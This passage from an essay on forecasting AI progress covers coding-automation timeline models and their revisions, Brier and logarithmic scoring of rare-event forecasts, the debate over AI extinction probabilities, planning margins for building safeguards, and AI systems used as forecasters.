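or May 2028. Starting from 4 times, the average in an Anthropic staff survey, it takes about 13 months. Starting from 1.2 times, the top of the range in a METR study that METR itself thinks was biased downward, it takes 33. In the full model, all three ways of estimating the requirement gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. It is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because the rest of the model is the same each time.

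The median dates for coding automation moved earlier through 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives the figures for early 2026 and April.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The two men used the same model, but their forecasts differed by more than two years. Lifland was very unsure of his, giving a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

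METR then estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which was very unlikely under even the most aggressive forecast by Lifland and colleagues. In November, the group kept only the simulations that matched the new estimate. The median date for AI that could replace a company's whole research staff became February 2027, while a simple extrapolation gave July or September. This filtering is reasonable if only the model's parameters were wrong, but if the model left something out, the remaining simulations may match the data for the wrong reasons. The group looked for the cause of its error but reached no firm conclusion.

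METR's simpler model has eight parameters. If AI does a share f of the research tasks, and does them very quickly, human researchers can concentrate on the rest and work 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast at 50% and 100 times as fast at 99%. With deliberately cautious assumptions, the median date for 99% automation was late 2032. Nobody can test the model properly on earlier years, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The automated share rises along a smooth S-curve, so progress can accelerate but can't jump. Anyone who expects another invention as important as the Transformer has to add it separately.

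The AI Futures Project also leaves politics out of its dates, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that forecasters who did well on AI capabilities have done much worse on politics. For example, *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but China has not done so.

### Scoring forecasts of rare events

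Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and another gives it 10%, roughly what the superforecasters and experts gave the olympiad gold medal. Lower scores are better:

| Score | Forecast of 2% | Forecast of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, event happens | 0.960 | 0.810 |
| Brier, event doesn't happen | 0.0004 | 0.010 |
| Logarithmic, event happens | 3.91 | 2.30 |
| Logarithmic, event doesn't happen | 0.02 | 0.11 |

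Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% probability and another gives it 2%. If the event happens, the 10% forecaster scores better on both the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. But if they give the same probabilities on similar questions and nothing happens, the 2% forecaster catches up after 19 questions on the logarithmic score and 16 on the Brier score.

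If one forecaster gives an event a 2% probability and another gives it 10%, its occurrence shifts the odds between them by a factor of five toward the second. But events with a true probability of 2% sometimes happen, so one event is little evidence of whether either forecaster is well calibrated. Across 50 independent questions with these forecasts, the first would expect one event and the second five, and the results would usually be enough to distinguish them. AI milestones tend to arrive together, so 50 questions about AI may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent ones.

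More data doesn't solve the problem for the far tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no proper scoring rule (one that rewards honest forecasts) can reliably separate distributions with different tails. For example, mixing a power law with α = 1 into a normal distribution, at a weight of one in a million, makes the mean infinite but hardly changes the expected score. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) therefore proposes checking calibration in the tail directly. A basic check, which still needs many cases, compares the sum of the stated chances of passing a high threshold with the number of times it was passed.

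Judging forecasters only on dramatic events can favor the worse forecaster. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues showed this with a simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and another added 2.5 to every one of those forecasts. Over all cases, the average squared error was 0.67 for the first and 6.96 for the second. On the largest 5% of outcomes, it was 2.12 for the first and 1.61 for the second, so the deliberately bad forecaster scored better. Ranking AI forecasters by the mathematics results of 2026 alone risks the same mistake.

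### The objection that these numbers are guesses

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, reject probabilities of human extinction from AI as a basis for policy. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases or a reliable theory. Astronomers can use both to estimate asteroid risk, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of extinction from AI have no such support and rest on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

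A good record elsewhere wouldn't help, in their view, because exaggerating rare risks hardly affects a forecaster's scores. They imagine two forecasters who both know every true probability, but one never gives a probability below 1%. Telling them apart would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

Those figures are much too high for most practical comparisons, because they assume that the two people forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%. A similar calculation then gives roughly 100,000 questions with either score, or about 1,000 if all the questions concern such rare events. Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events that are really one in a million, almost certainly none will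 happen, whereas the chance of that would be only 5% if the forecasts were right.

Exaggerated tails are therefore detectable when there are hundreds of comparable questions. Human extinction has no comparable questions, so the objection depends on the lack of a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor are largely right about that. A government can't trust a cost-benefit calculation based on a single probability when reasonable choices give anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

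The objection is much weaker against forecasts of jumps in capability. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a reference class can fit more or less well, and they accept forecasts of AI milestones because forecasters can build a track record on them. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the policies should also help if the risk is high, which seems right. A government that rejects every burdensome precaution is also relying on a risk estimate, in this case a low one. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom, but that only settles who should justify an estimate and doesn't make the low estimate more reliable.

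### Inflated tails and planning margins

After being surprised a few times, a forecaster may start to give every dramatic outcome a generous probability. The logarithmic score encourages this, since giving 0% to something that happens brings an infinite penalty. Forecasters can check these probabilities against past trends. For example, a 10% chance each year of a ten-year jump in chess programs implies a 97% chance of at least one in the 34 years of ratings, but there was none.

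Forecasters who expect rapid change can also overestimate its pace. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put measurable progress at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and later at about 75%, so a company that had hired or borrowed according to the scenario would have done so too early.

Planners can sometimes leave a margin instead of trying to predict the jump. Suppose a safeguard takes six months to build and must be ready before AI systems reach a time horizon of 1,000 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows 3.2 times in six months, so work could wait until the horizon reaches about 315 hours. If progress doubled in speed, the horizon would grow about tenfold. A single jump like the one from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 (2.4 times) would raise that to 24 times. To allow for both, work would have to start at about 41 hours, roughly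 a working week, which GPT-6 Astra has already reached.

To set a margin, a planner doesn't need the exact probability of a jump but does need to decide how large a jump to cover. If jump sizes have a heavy tail, no margin covers every jump, and a larger margin means starting earlier on work that may prove unnecessary. Margins suit precautions that require few resources or are easy to reverse, such as preparing a security upgrade. They work much less well when the precaution is to stop developing AI, because a false alarm would do a lot of harm and people will want to know how likely the danger is.

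### AI forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes the usual design as a leading language model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that such systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). By late August AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition. De Neufville works with a company that builds these systems, but a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

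Their record on AI itself is much worse. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September. Repeated errors in the same direction are stronger evidence of bias than one such miss. Averaging the predictions of many AI forecasters may not help much, since most of them rely on a few similar language models and probably make similar mistakes.

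AI systems could still be useful for this kind of problem because they are cheap to question. A forecaster could ask for the chance of passing each of 50 thresholds and get a whole distribution, or ask how the answer changes if computing growth stops. Answers to such conditional questions need care, because AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions when the institute tested this about a year earlier. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI systems were still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

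The institute is now testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Researchers can replay a game from the same saved point as many times as they like and count how often each outcome occurs. Thousands of these replays could show how often rare outcomes happen and whether forecasters gave them accurate probabilities, which is hard to check in real history because it has too few comparable cases. Until someone has run such a test, forecasters' success on ordinary questions is weak evidence that they can judge the chance of a large jump in AI capability.
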